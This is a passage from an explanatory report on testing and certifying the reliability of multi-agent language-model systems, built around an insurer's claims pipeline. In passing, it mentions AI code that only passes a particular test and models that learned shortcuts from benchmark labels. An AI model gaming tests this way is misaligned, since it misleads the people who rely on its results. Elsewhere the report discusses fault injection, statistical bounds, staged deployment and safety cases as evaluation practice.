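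Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 8,000 series of 500 tasks for a system whose reliability was exactly at the 80% threshold. With each of six values of λ, the test wrongly approved the system in at most 4.7% of the series. λ matters more for good systems. The test approves a system that is 90% reliable after roughly 80 tasks with a λ of 0.625, and after roughly 260 with a λ of 0.125. With the largest value they tried, 1.24, it would usually never approve that system, because a single failure cuts the score by 99%.

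Once the score reaches 20, the approval stands whatever happens next. Bhardwaj and colleagues gave an approved system 340 failures in a row, and it stayed approved. This is correct, because the test shows only that the system exceeded the threshold at some point. The insurer needs separate monitoring to find out whether the system still exceeds it.

### Injecting faults

Some faults are so rare that a developer could wait years to see how the system handles them, so testers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. The earlier examples involved wrong facts, such as a misstated cost in a financial report, but Zhou and colleagues interfered with the messages between agents. They intercepted a message after one agent sent it and delayed it, corrupted it, removed part of it or dropped it. Their study covered more than 29,000 runs, with 100 tasks and three ways of connecting the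 agents.

When a fault reached its target, 80.2% of runs failed. Among the failures with complete detection records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of a problem, but this share was 76.2% when only part of a message was missing. For example, if the policy agent's summary loses its last paragraph, which contains an exclusion, the rest still reads like a complete summary, so nothing prompts the calculation agent to stop.

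Success after a fault depended heavily on how the agents were connected. A flat arrangement succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, compared with 3.3% for a sequential one and 3.2% for a hierarchy. Nearly all of this advantage came from faults in the last handoff, where agents in the flat arrangement could still get the evidence by another route. On a matched set of runs with faults, changing to the flat arrangement fixed 19% to 27% of the failures, while changing the model fixed less than 5%, because even a better model can't use information it never receives.

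Like REPA's susceptibility scores, these figures must be combined with how often such faults occur in use to give a failure rate. If part of a message goes missing on 1 claim in 1,000 and 80% of those claims then fail, 0.08% of the insurer's claims fail this way.

The meaning of a test result also depends on what the agents could have noticed. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same injected fault and outcome but differ in whether later information contradicted the fault. Suppose a tester changes a claim from $400 to $4,000 and the system overpays. If a later agent saw a receipt for $400, the test has exposed a weakness in that agent. If no agent saw a receipt, the test shows only that the system has no second source for the amount, and a more careful agent would not have helped.

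Results can also change with the setting. *OrchestraBench* (2026) injected five kinds of fault into a chain of arithmetic steps, then presented the same calculation as a loan application passing through four roles. The agent recovered from every tool failure in the arithmetic version by working out the answer itself, but it recovered from 70% in the loan version. The insurer therefore can't assume that a recovery rate from a simple test will hold for its own claims.

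### Finding the agent responsible

When the system fails a test, the developer needs to find out which agent to repair. Doing this by hand means reading long records of what the agents did, so researchers have tried to automate it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure records from 127 multi-agent systems. People have marked the agent responsible for each failure and the step where the earliest decisive mistake occurred.

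*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) describes a method that works backwards from the final result, following handoffs and any numbers, names or phrases that recur in earlier steps. It then gives a language model the full details of the connected steps and a brief summary of everything else.

| Test set | Average length | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated systems | 9 steps | 71.4% | 52.4% |
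| Who&When, hand-built systems | 52 steps | 65.5% | 32.8% |
| LongRCA | 156 steps | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The first two rows used Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across both rows combined, the method found the right agent 69.6% of the time and the right step 46.2%. When Sonnet 5.5 just read the whole record, it found the right step 28.3% of the time.

Accuracy is much lower on the long records, but length may not be the only reason. The last row used a different model, GLM-5.3-Flash, and on LongRCA the model did not receive the correct answer to the original task. Even so, a developer who relied on the method would look at the wrong step more than half the time in two of the three test sets.

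A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, was built by replaying the start of a successful run, injecting an error and letting the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it includes only the cases in which the error turned success into failure. The cause of each of its 12,326 failed runs is therefore known, so people don't need to judge what went wrong.

Injected errors can be too easy to spot. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two of the agent systems in *Who&When Pro*. A simple program that looked at the wording of each step separately found the faulty step in 100% of runs from one system, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. On the other system, the program found it in 95% of runs.

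In that first system, the written reasoning also stopped at the injected error. Models trained on its labels learned to rely on this and scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added ordinary reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points for the trained models and by at most 9 points for untrained models. On another benchmark, a similar word-based program found 65.7% of injected errors but only 20.0% of natural ones.

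An insurer choosing such a tool should therefore try it on failures that occurred naturally in its own system. It can also check a suggestion by correcting the output of the suggested step and rerunning the rest of the chain, as in the earlier test for inherited mistakes. Even if the payment then comes out right, another correction might also have worked. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting the steps their method identifies makes failed runs succeed.

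### Testing in stages

Laboratory tests leave open how the system will behave with real customers, while a full launch would expose everyone to its mistakes. In their 2025 report for the Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues recommend four stages that gradually increase the possible harm. The insurer could apply them as follows:

1. *Simulation.* The agents process invented claims, including odd ones designed to cause trouble.
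2. *Sandbox.* They process copies of old claims in a realistic setting, but the payment tool is not connected to a bank.
3. *Pilot.* They handle a small number of real claims, and an employee approves each payment.
4. *Full use with monitoring.* They pay claims alone, while employees check a sample and follow up complaints.

If the results of one stage differ from the previous stage's, the developer should find out why before going further. For example, if the system fails on 1% of old claims in the sandbox but 4% of new ones in the pilot, the old claims may no longer represent what customers send.

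The pilot can also make the system look better than it is. Reid and colleagues note that close human supervision may hide problems between agents. If the employee corrects a date before approving a payment and doesn't report it, the insurer won't learn that the reading agent gets dates wrong. The insurer should record every correction and count it as a failure of the system.

Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for the gap between simulation and reality, with a larger factor for a less realistic simulation. They give no way to calculate the factor, so choosing it is a matter of judgement. If a simulation produces no failures, the method also gives an estimate of zero, however large the factor. The insurer could instead apply the factor to the upper bound on the failure rate. After 600 simulated claims without a failure, that bound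 is 0.5%, and a factor of 5 would raise it to 2.5%.

Rare failures are also hard to find in simulation. Reid and colleagues advise developers to look for them by stressing the system, for instance by including a malfunctioning agent, rather than by running it many times under normal conditions.

### When a model changes

As Pan and colleagues warned, these results apply only to the version that the developer tested. This is a serious limitation because a company that rents its models may not control when they change. In interviews about software-engineering agents for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer said that "a model-version change may cause the whole system to regress or improve".

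*Agents that Matter* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on replacing a sub-agent's model. It tested a team of agents that played a crafting game, all running on Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and then replaced the model in some of them. With most substitutes, replacing one agent's model changed the average success rate by a few percentage points. When three agents ran on Llama-3.1-8B, the team did about as well as before, but with Qwen3 models it did 5 to 6 points worse. One very small model produced almost no useful actions, so giving it to an agent was much like removing the agent.

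A stronger model can also make a system worse. *MuninAI* (2026) describes results from AstaBench, a benchmark for scientific research agents, in which a frontier model modestly improved a general agent but lowered the scores of several specialised ones that developers had built around the behaviour of earlier models. The next part of a system may depend on such behaviour. For example, it may need an amount written as "300", while the new model writes "$300.00".

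A change of format can be almost invisible in an average score. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models on an instruction-following test. The latest version change lowered the score by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under looser marking. The looser marking may be more relevant when a person reads the answer, but the strict marking may be a better guide in a chain, where a program or another agent has to use it.

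To see what an update has changed, the insurer should run the old and new systems on the same claims and compare the results claim by claim. If the old version fails on 50 of 1,000 claims and the new one on 45, the update may have fixed 35 failures and introduced 30 new ones. If the new failures include payments to the wrong account, the insurer may prefer the old version even though it fails on more claims.

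Some of these changes will be due to chance. If a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on each claim, two runs of the *same* version on 1,000 claims will show about 90 that seem to have broken and 90 that seem to have improved. The insurer therefore needs to run the changed claims several times before it blames the update. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a piece of code from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The paper takes this as a sign of an unannounced change by the provider, but ordinary variation between runs could have had the same effect.

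Automatic screening can catch some bad updates before they go into use. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested a system that compares each new version of a robot's component with the old one. The system accepted all 18 good versions and stopped 18 of the 24 faulty ones, including all those whose ordinary behaviour had become worse. The six it missed had apparently all become worse at recovering from errors. An insurer that repeats only its ordinary tests after an update could miss the same kind of fault, so it should repeat the fault-injection tests as well.

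## Calculating a guarantee for the whole from tests of the parts

Testing the assembled system gives the most direct evidence about it, but a developer has to repeat much of the work after every change. If the insurer replaces the model behind its policy agent, testing that agent alone and calculating the effect on the whole system would take less work. To rely on the calculated result, the insurer needs a certificate, which is a lower bound on reliability stated with its confidence level, its assumptions and the conditions under which the developer obtained it. For example, the insurer might certify that its system pays at least 80% of claims correctly, with 95% confidence, for the current mix of claims and the current models.

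### Contracts with a probability

The contracts described earlier require an agent to keep its guarantee on every run where its assumption is true. No language model can do that, so a probabilistic contract requires only that the agent keep its guarantee with at least a stated probability. The idea predates language-model agents. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (Delahaye and Caillaud, 2008) treats some of a component's inputs as random and shows that engineers can still analyse a system's reliability part by part.

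Researchers define the probability that a component satisfies its contract in different ways. *ScenicProver* (2025), which presents a tool for verifying systems with machine-learning components, counts a run as satisfying the contract if the guarantee is true or the assumption is false. Bhardwaj and colleagues count only the runs that start with the assumption true. Suppose the policy agent assumes that it receives the right date, which happens on 100 of 1,000 claims, and it returns the right terms on 50 of those 100. It satisfies its contract 95% of the time by the broader definition and 50% of the time by the narrower one. A developer who wants to know how good the agent is needs the narrower figure, because the broader one counts the other 900 claims as successes whatever terms the agent returns.

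Bhardwaj and colleagues also allow for brief lapses. Their contracts contain hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break for a short time. An agent satisfies the contract if each of the following has a probability of at least p:

- The agent obeys every hard rule for the whole session.
- Whenever the share of soft rules it obeys drops below 1 − δ, the share recovers within k steps.

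Suppose the letters agent has ten soft rules about tone and layout, with δ = 0.1 and k = 2. It may break one rule at any time, but if it breaks two, it must correct at least one within two steps.

The four conditions for connecting agents are enough when each agent keeps its guarantee every time. To multiply probabilities, Bhardwaj and colleagues need an extra condition:

P(B keeps its contract | A kept its contract and the handoff worked) = P(B keeps its contract | the handoff worked)

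This means that once the handoff has worked, knowing whether A kept its contract gives no further information about B. The two-agent chain then has a reliability of at least p_A × p_B × p_h, where p_h is the probability that the handoff works. If each agent has a reliability of 0.95 and p_h is 0.98, the lower bound is about 0.88. The software that Bhardwaj and colleagues released can calculate this product, but users have to check all five conditions themselves.

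The extra condition fails whenever some claims are hard for both agents. In an experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, two agents on one model both succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, while multiplying their success rates gives 38.1%. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore advise developers not to multiply the reliabilities of agents that share a model, although for a chain like this one the product underestimates reliability, which is the safer error.

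### The lowest reliability that fits the measurements

Without the independence condition, a developer who knows only the separate success rates can calculate only the Fréchet bounds, which are often too wide to be useful. Bhardwaj and colleagues narrow these bounds by also measuring how often agents succeed together. In their example, the developer wants to know how often three agents all succeed. Each agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and each pair succeeds together on 46.5%.

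Suppose agent A succeeds on 600 of 1,000 tasks, and agents B and C each succeed on 465 of those 600. B's and C's successes add up to 930, which is 330 more than 600, so they must overlap on at least 330 tasks. All three agents therefore succeed on at least 33.0% of the 1,000 tasks. They all succeed on at most 46.5%, because A and B both succeed on only 465.

| Method | Estimated share of tasks on which all three succeed |
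|---|---|
| Multiplying the single rates | 0.216 |
| Fréchet lower bound from the single rates | 0 |
| Fitted statistical model | 0.392 |
| Lowest value that fits the single and pair rates | 0.330 |

The product contradicts the measurements, since independent agents with these success rates would succeed together on 36% of tasks, not the measured 46.5%. The Fréchet bound is correct but useless. The fitted model gives the highest figure, but it depends on an assumption that the measurements cannot confirm.

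This table shows three ways 1,000 tasks could turn out. In all three, each agent succeeds on 600 tasks, and both agents in each pair succeed on 465.

| | Lowest case | Fitted model | Highest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three succeed | 330 | 392 | 465 |
| Exactly two succeed | 405 | 219 | 0 |
| Exactly one succeeds | 0 | 186 | 405 |
| None succeeds | 265 | 203 | 130 |

A majority vote does best in the case that is worst for a chain. At least two agents succeed on 735 tasks in that case, but on only 465 in the chain's best case. If the insurer's agents vote, the insurer should therefore look for the lowest possible number of majority successes instead.

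With more agents or unequal rates, a computer can do the same search by linear programming, a method for finding the lowest or highest value of a sum when the unknowns have to satisfy given equations and inequalities. It works like this:

1. The developer lists every pattern of success and failure. Three agents have 2³ = 8 patterns.
2. Each pattern gets an unknown share of the tasks. The shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1.
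3. The shares must match the measurements. For example, the patterns in which A and B both succeed must add up to 0.465.
4. The computer finds the shares that make success by all the agents as rare as possible.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that these measurements cannot guarantee a reliability above this floor, because a system could match all of them and have a reliability exactly at the floor. To certify a higher figure, the developer has to measure something more.

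The number of patterns doubles with each agent. Four agents have 16 patterns and eight have 256, but fifty have more than 10¹⁵, far too many to work through. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest certifying small groups of agents and combining the results, but they have not worked out how much this would lower the floor.

### Sampling error and the four-agent result

The measured rates are estimates, so Bhardwaj and colleagues replace each one with a confidence interval and let the program use any rates inside the intervals. They divide a 5% total chance of error among the measurements, so with six measurements, each interval has at most a 0.83% chance of missing the true rate. If all the intervals contain the true rates, the real system is one of the cases the program covers, so the lowest value among those cases cannot exceed the real system's value. This gives a lower bound with 95% confidence,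 however the agents' failures are related.

The allowance for sampling error can be large. In the three-agent example, the certified floor would be roughly 0.2 after 1,000 tasks and 0.29 after 10,000. It would approach 0.33 with more tasks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues applied the method to 717 tasks and four agents that shared a model:

| Measurements | Possible range if the rates were exact | Certified floor |
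|---|---|---|
| Each agent and each pair (10 in total) | 0.508 to 0.557 | 0.2455 |
| Also each group of three (14 in total) | 0.527 to 0.534 | 0.4116 |

All four agents succeeded on 53.3% of the tasks. Adding the groups of three raised the floor by almost 17 percentage points without any new tests. Most of the remaining gap comes from sampling error, since exact rates would have put the floor at 52.7%.

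Extra measurements can also lower the floor, because dividing the 5% among more intervals makes each one wider. A developer can prevent this by dividing the 5% among all 14 intervals from the start, even if the program uses only ten. Here, this lowered the floor for single agents and pairs slightly, from 0.2455 to 0.2357.

For these data, though, a simpler method gives a better result. All four agents attempted every task, so the developer can count the 382 tasks on which all of them succeeded. The ordinary 95% lower bound from that count is about 0.50, well above 0.41. Bhardwaj and colleagues include this direct bound for cases where the whole system has run on the same tasks. The linear program is useful when it hasn't, for example because different teams have tested different pairs of agents.

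The experiment also does not show how well the method works when one agent's output becomes another's input. Although Bhardwaj and colleagues call the four agents stages, the agents did the same tasks separately so that a program could combine their verdicts.

All of this evidence comes from the people who designed the method. The lead author is affiliated with Qualixar, which develops the software that the paper evaluates. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose this and have published their analysis scripts and scoring code, but share the detailed task records only on request. They registered some of their hypotheses in advance, but not the four-agent analysis.

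### Why more data can make a guarantee worse

A developer might prefer the fitted model's 0.392 to the certified 0.330. The model assumes that each task has a single level of difficulty that affects all the agents, that difficulty follows a bell curve across tasks, and that the remaining variation in each agent's performance is random and independent of the other agents. Once fitted to the single and pair rates, the model gives one value instead of a range.

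However, the single and pair rates cannot show whether the model is right. In the lowest case in the table, those rates are the same, but all three agents succeed on only 33.0% of tasks. If the real system is that case, the model's estimate is 6.2 percentage points too high, and testing more tasks does not reduce the error.

To turn the model's estimate into a guarantee, the developer subtracts a margin for sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. If the margin is 5 points with 250 tasks, it is 2.5 points with 1,000, so the typical guarantee rises from about 34% to about 37%. Both are too high, since the true figure is 33%, and the one based on more data is further off. An unlucky sample can still push the guarantee low enough to be true when there are few tasks, but this almost never happens when there are many.

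Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated 200 tests of each size and counted how often a supposed 95% guarantee was true:

| Tasks in each test | Guarantee true when the model is wrong | Guarantee true when the model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 36% | 95% |
| 500 | 7% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 96% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 94% |

The lower bound from linear programming held in all 1,600 simulated tests. An earlier version of the paper reported a similar collapse in a simulation where the fitted model was correct. Bhardwaj and colleagues have since corrected this mistake, because the collapse cannot occur when the fitted model is correct.

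The wrong-model case is a deliberate worst case. It contains no tasks on which exactly one agent succeeds, which would be odd in practice. In the four-agent data, the pair rates were consistent with a reliability between 0.508 and 0.557, and the observed reliability was 0.533, so a fitted model could have been wrong by only a few percentage points. But the developer could confirm this only by counting how often all the agents succeed together, and would then no longer need the model.

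### Adding back shared failures

Linear programming isn't practical for a long chain, but a developer can improve the Fréchet lower bound by hand. That bound starts at 1 and subtracts each agent's failure rate. If two agents fail on the same claim, it counts that claim twice, even though only one payment is wrong.

It is tempting to correct this by adding back the joint failure rate of every pair. If fᵢ is the rate at which agent i fails and fᵢⱼ is the rate at which agents i and j both fail, the formula for three agents would be

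1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃) + (f₁₂ + f₁₃ + f₂₃)

With two agents, this kind of correction gives the exact answer. With three, the result can be too high to serve as a lower bound. Suppose all three agents fail on the same 10% of claims. The formula gives 1 − 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0, but the chain succeeds on only 90% of claims. The formula subtracts each failed claim three times and then adds it back three times, so the result doesn't reflect the failures.

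The valid correction adds back only pairs that form a tree, which means that they link all the agents without making a loop:

R ≥ 1 − (sum of all fᵢ) + (sum of fᵢⱼ for the pairs in the tree)

For three agents, any two of the three pairs form a tree. The example then gives 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, which is correct. A tree has at most r − 1 links among any r agents. If r agents fail on a claim, the formula subtracts the claim r times and adds it back at most r − 1 times, so overall it subtracts every failed claim at least once. The statistician David Hunter published this bound in 1976.

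In the earlier example with three agents at 60%, each agent fails on 40% of tasks and each pair fails together on 26.5%. Adding back the joint failure rates of two pairs gives 1 − 1.2 + 0.53 = 0.33, the same result as linear programming gives. Adding back all three gives 0.595, which is too high, because the measurements imply that all three agents succeed together on at most 46.5% of tasks.

The tree bound also works for long chains. For twenty agents that each succeed 95% of the time, the Fréchet lower bound is zero. If each pair of neighbouring agents fails together on 4% of tasks, adding back the joint failure rates of the 19 pairs raises the bound to 1 − 1.0 + 0.76 = 0.76. To allow for sampling error, the developer should use high estimates of the individual failure rates and low estimates of the joint failure rates.

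### Guarantees for a cascade of models

Shared failure is easier to handle in a cascade, where a cheap model tries each task first and more expensive models take over when it is unsure. Suppose the insurer reads its forms this way. Each model gives a confidence score with its answer. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system accepts the answer and stops. Otherwise, the next model tries. For 1,000 forms, the results might be:

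| Model | Forms accepted | Accepted but wrong | Error rate among accepted forms | Share of all forms accepted but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 700 | 14 | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Medium | 200 | 10 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Large | 80 | 6 | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| Whole cascade | 980 | 30 | 3.1% | 3.0% |

The system accepts at most one answer for each form, so the figures in the last column add up exactly to the total, even if the models have the same weaknesses. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, use this to divide an overall risk budget among the models:

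1. On one set of tasks, the developer builds several candidate cascades, with a risk budget and a confidence threshold for each model.
2. On a second set, the developer chooses the candidate with the best balance of accuracy and cost.
3. For each model, the developer runs the whole cascade on a further set of tasks and checks whether that model's wrong accepted answers stay within its budget.
4. If every model passes, the cascade goes into use. If any model fails, the developer uses a fallback chosen in advance.

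The separate sets are important because a cascade that looks best on one set of tasks may owe part of its advantage to luck.

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the tasks carries no information, so the next task is like those in the tests. The method belongs to a family called conformal risk control, whose standard calculation counts the next task as an error. If a model accepts 9 wrong answers in 999 tasks, its calculated risk is (9 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 1%.

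Sun and colleagues prove that the procedure's risk of accepting a wrong answer stays within the total budget *on average* over the random choice of test data and the next task. This guarantee is weaker than 95% confidence in one particular system, because a cascade can pass its checks by luck and still exceed the budget. A fallback that accepts no answers also counts as zero risk, which lowers the average without making the cascades that pass their checks safer.

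The guarantee does not cover tasks on which no model is confident enough. The cascade still returns its most confident answer for these, but does not count it as accepted. In the insurer's example, 20 forms are in this group. If the cascade misreads 15 of them, 4.5% of all forms are wrong, although the risk the guarantee covers is only 3%. The insurer could avoid this by sending those 20 forms to an employee.

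In experiments on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and everyday situations (HellaSwag), all three models in the cascade passed their checks when the system was allowed to accept wrong answers on up to 45% of tasks. This shows the procedure can work, but a system with such a high limit is far from suitable for paying claims.

Sun and colleagues' method, which checks each model separately, reduced the observed risk by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points compared with a method that checks only the total risk. The differences are all multiples of a third of a point, as they would be if each test had 300 questions. In that case, the gains amount to two to six questions. The cascade also cost 30% less to run on HellaSwag. A more dependable advantage is that when a check fails, the developer learns which model exceeded its budget.

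In the insurer's four-agent chain, unlike in the cascade, every agent works on every claim, so several may fail on the same one. The insurer could still add up the agents' failures without double-counting by attributing each failed claim to the first agent that failed, but it would have to run the assembled chain to identify that agent.

### Choosing agents by their largest losses

The methods described so far count every result as a success or a failure, but a wrong payment of $50,000 matters much more than one of $5. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, considers the size of losses when choosing which agents to combine. It uses two measures from finance. At the 5% level, value-at-risk is the smallest amount that losses exceed on no more than 5% of tasks, and conditional value-at-risk is the average loss over the worst 5% of tasks.

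These measures can favour different agents. Suppose one payment agent loses $50 on 8% of claims, and another loses $10,000 on 1% of claims.

| | Frequent small losses | Rare large losses |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per claim | $4 | $100 |
| Value-at-risk at 5% | $50 | $0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk at 5% | $50 | $2,000 |

The agent with the $10,000 losses scores better on value-at-risk because those losses are rare enough to fall within the 5% of outcomes that the measure excludes. An insurer worried about large losses should use conditional value-at-risk or a stricter level, such as 0.1%.

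The paper represents the choices as a graph in which each link is an agent and each route through the graph is a possible team. With ten steps and three candidate agents for each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 teams. The algorithm avoids trying them all by using dynamic programming, which builds good routes from the best routes to earlier points.

To estimate a team's value-at-risk, the algorithm uses the union bound, the same reasoning that gives the Fréchet lower bound. If one agent loses more than $100 on at most 2% of claims, and the next loses more than $200 on at most 3%, their combined loss exceeds $300 on at most 5% of claims. This holds whether or not their large losses fall on the same claims. If they do, the true share may be closer to 3%, so the estimate can overstate the team's risk.

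*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* proves that the algorithm's choice is asymptotically near-optimal for a broad class of losses. The proof doesn't bound how far the choice may be from the best one after a given number of tests, so the algorithm is more useful to the insurer for choosing agents than for certifying the result. In the experiments, the algorithm approximated value-at-risk well and found the best teams, but the agents were trained by reinforcement learning on control tasks similar to video games. Teams of language-model agents could be harder to assess, because an agent's losses may depend heavily on what the previous agent wrote.

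### What makes a certificate void

Bhardwaj and colleagues limit a certificate to the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents under which the developer obtained it. A change in any of these voids the certificate. The cascade guarantee similarly covers only a fixed cascade and tasks like those in the tests.

In an earlier example, a chain of four agents was 85% reliable when a fifth of the claims were hard. If a storm raises that share to half, the chain's reliability falls to 67.5%. A certificate of 80% reliability would then be false, even though no agent has changed.

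Replacing the model in one of four agents puts half of the 14 measurements out of date: the agent's own success rate and those of the three pairs and three groups of three that include it. In a chain, the other measurements may change too, because later agents now receive different input. Calculating from the parts may therefore save much less work after an update than the insurer hoped.

Changing how agents are connected can void a certificate even if every model stays the same. Measurements taken while agents worked separately no longer apply once one agent starts to read another's output. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn against combining separate test results into one table and treating it as a record of the whole system. The resulting certificate would be unsound, and the mistake would not be visible in the table.

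Missing results can have a similar effect. In one side experiment, 1,365 of 2,000 tasks produced no usable answer, nearly all because the model returned an empty response. If the developer leaves such tasks out, the certificate covers only the tasks the agent answered, which may be the easier ones.

Finally, the confidence level is wrong if the test results depend on each other. To see how much this matters, Bhardwaj and colleagues recalculated their floors as if they had tested only two-thirds as many tasks. The floor for the four agents fell from 0.412 to 0.385, while the floors for two-agent systems with 6,000 tasks fell by less than 0.004.

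That allowance is enough for mild dependence between successive tasks, but not for repeated runs of the same few claims, which may provide no more evidence than one trial per claim.

A sudden change, such as a new model, gives the developer a clear reason to renew the certificate. Gradual changes in the tasks are harder to deal with, because Bhardwaj and colleagues have not measured how quickly such drift makes a certificate unreliable.

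## What developers can promise before high-stakes use

Few customers will ask an insurer for a certificate. They want to know what it promises when agents handle their claims, and the insurer should promise only what it can deliver. It could make four kinds of promise:

| Promise | Example | Support it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced limit | No payment above $500 goes out without an employee's approval | Correct code, and no other route from the agents to the money |
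| Statistical bound | With 95% confidence, the system pays fewer than 1% of household claims wrongly | Enough independent trials on a random sample of current claims |
| Test result | The system paid 196 of 200 test claims correctly | A record of the test |
| Undertaking | The insurer will check 200 payments a month, stop the system if it finds five errors, and correct every wrong payment | Staff, money and a reliable way to switch the system off |

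The enforced limit is the strongest of these because it holds on every claim, whatever the agents do, but it is also the narrowest. A ban on payments above $500 does not protect a customer who should receive $300 and gets $30. The statistical bound covers underpayments too, but it allows some failures and applies only to the versions and mix of claims tested.

The insurer's test result supports a weaker promise than its 2% error rate suggests. If the insurer drew its 200 claims at random, four errors give a 95% upper bound of about 4.5% on the true error rate. If an employee picked 200 tidy forms, the insurer can't calculate a bound for ordinary claims from the result, though it can still use the same forms to compare two versions of its system.

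An undertaking is a promise about what the insurer itself will do, so the insurer can keep it even when the agents fail. For example, the insurer could promise to stop the system whenever a monthly check of 200 payments finds five or more errors. If the system pays 1% of claims wrongly, the insurer will stop it needlessly in about 5% of months. If the error rate jumps to 4%, the first check has about a 90% chance of stopping the system, but at 1,000 claims a month, about 40 customers will already have received the wrong amount.

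Monitoring also requires measuring how much the system was used. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. However, the monthly counts varied more than they would if the events were independent, and once the analysis allowed for this, the fall was no longer distinguishable from zero. An insurer that announces fewer complaints this month could also be mistaking chance variation for improvement, or might have handled fewer claims.

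Compensation works well when money can repair the harm. The insurer can send a customer the missing $270, with interest, but it cannot retrieve a medical record that a stranger has read. To prevent that kind of harm, the insurer needs an enforced limit on what the system can do, or a person's approval before the system acts.

### What the supplier of a sub-agent can promise

Suppose the insurer buys its policy agent from a supplier. The supplier can promise that the agent cannot change a policy, if the supplier's own software enforces this. It can also give a statistical bound for inputs that meet stated assumptions, and commit to announcing model changes a month in advance. It cannot promise that customers will receive the right payment, because it controls neither the other agents nor the mix of claims. Only the insurer can promise that, and it must first test the assembled system.

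Car makers have long had a similar division of labour. A company that makes a braking controller may not know which cars will use it, so ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, lets it develop the controller as a "safety element out of context". For the policy agent, the procedure would look like this:

1. The supplier writes down the use it has in mind and what it assumes about the rest of the system. For example, it might assume that the agent receives the correct date of loss.
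2. The supplier sets safety requirements that fit those assumptions, then builds and tests the agent against them.
3. The insurer checks whether each assumption is true in its own system.
4. If one is false, the insurer changes its system or has the supplier change the agent. Either way, they work out which tests to repeat.

The third step can change the numbers considerably. Suppose the supplier has shown that its agent returns the right terms on 98% of claims with a correct date, and the insurer finds that its reading agent supplies the correct date on only 94%. The supplier's evidence then supports correct terms on at most 0.98 × 0.94 = 92% of the insurer's claims. The insurer would be making a false claim if it repeated the 98% to its customers, even though that figure is accurate for claims with a correct date.

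This procedure is less dependable for language models than for brakes, because a supplier may not know everything its agent relies on. For example, a test that uses tidy one-line summaries assumes a particular writing style, but nobody thought to list that assumption. The insurer therefore also has to test the agent in the system where it will be used, even if every listed assumption is true.

### Failure-rate targets in older safety standards

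Customers sometimes ask why AI developers cannot simply adopt the failure-rate targets of other industries. The best-known targets are in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, which sets limits for four safety integrity levels. For a function that acts only occasionally, such as closing a valve when pressure is too high, the limit is per demand, meaning each time the function has to act. For a function that works often or continuously, the limit is per hour.

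| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean trials to show the per-demand limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1 in 10 | Below 1 in 100,000 | 29 |
| 2 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1 million | 299 |
| 3 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 10 million | 2,995 |
| 4 | Below 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 100 million | 29,956 |

The last column applies the earlier formula for clean trials, at 95% confidence. The standard requires much more of a level 2 agent than 299 clean trials. Engineers can calculate how often hardware parts will wear out, but software fails because of design mistakes. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for specifying, designing and testing software, which become stricter at each level.

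Civil aviation makes the same distinction. American and European regulators set a target for aircraft systems of less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they do not allow any single failure to cause one. But DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, does not assign a failure rate to a program. Engineers trace the code to written requirements and, for the most critical software, show that their tests cover the code's structure thoroughly.

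This approach doesn't work for a language model, because nobody wrote a requirement for each of its billions of parameters, but it suits the short program that blocks payments above $500. The insurer could develop that program by the older methods and assume in its safety analysis that the agents will sometimes try to make any payment they can.

### Safety cases

A developer has to combine enforced limits, test results and commitments into an argument that others can examine. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. Its writer divides this main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support.

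The insurer's main claim might be that no customer's bank details will reach a stranger through the claims system. It could support this with two smaller claims, that the program between the records agent and the letters agent removes bank details and that the agents cannot exchange data in any other way. Inspecting the code would support the first, and reviewing the agents' permissions would support the second. An outside expert who finds a folder that both agents can use could then identify the second claim as the false one.

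Pan and colleagues recommend a similar document for reliability. It states the system's intended function, conditions of use and definition of failure, then gives the measurements, test results, monitoring plan and limits of the evidence. It also lists the changes that require new tests.

Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) makes such an argument. It argues that the company's models from summer 2025 did not pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excludes harm that people cause on purpose and lesser faults such as writing code that only passes a particular test. This narrow scope makes the argument easier to examine, but a developer could not cite the report as evidence that an agent reads insurance forms correctly.

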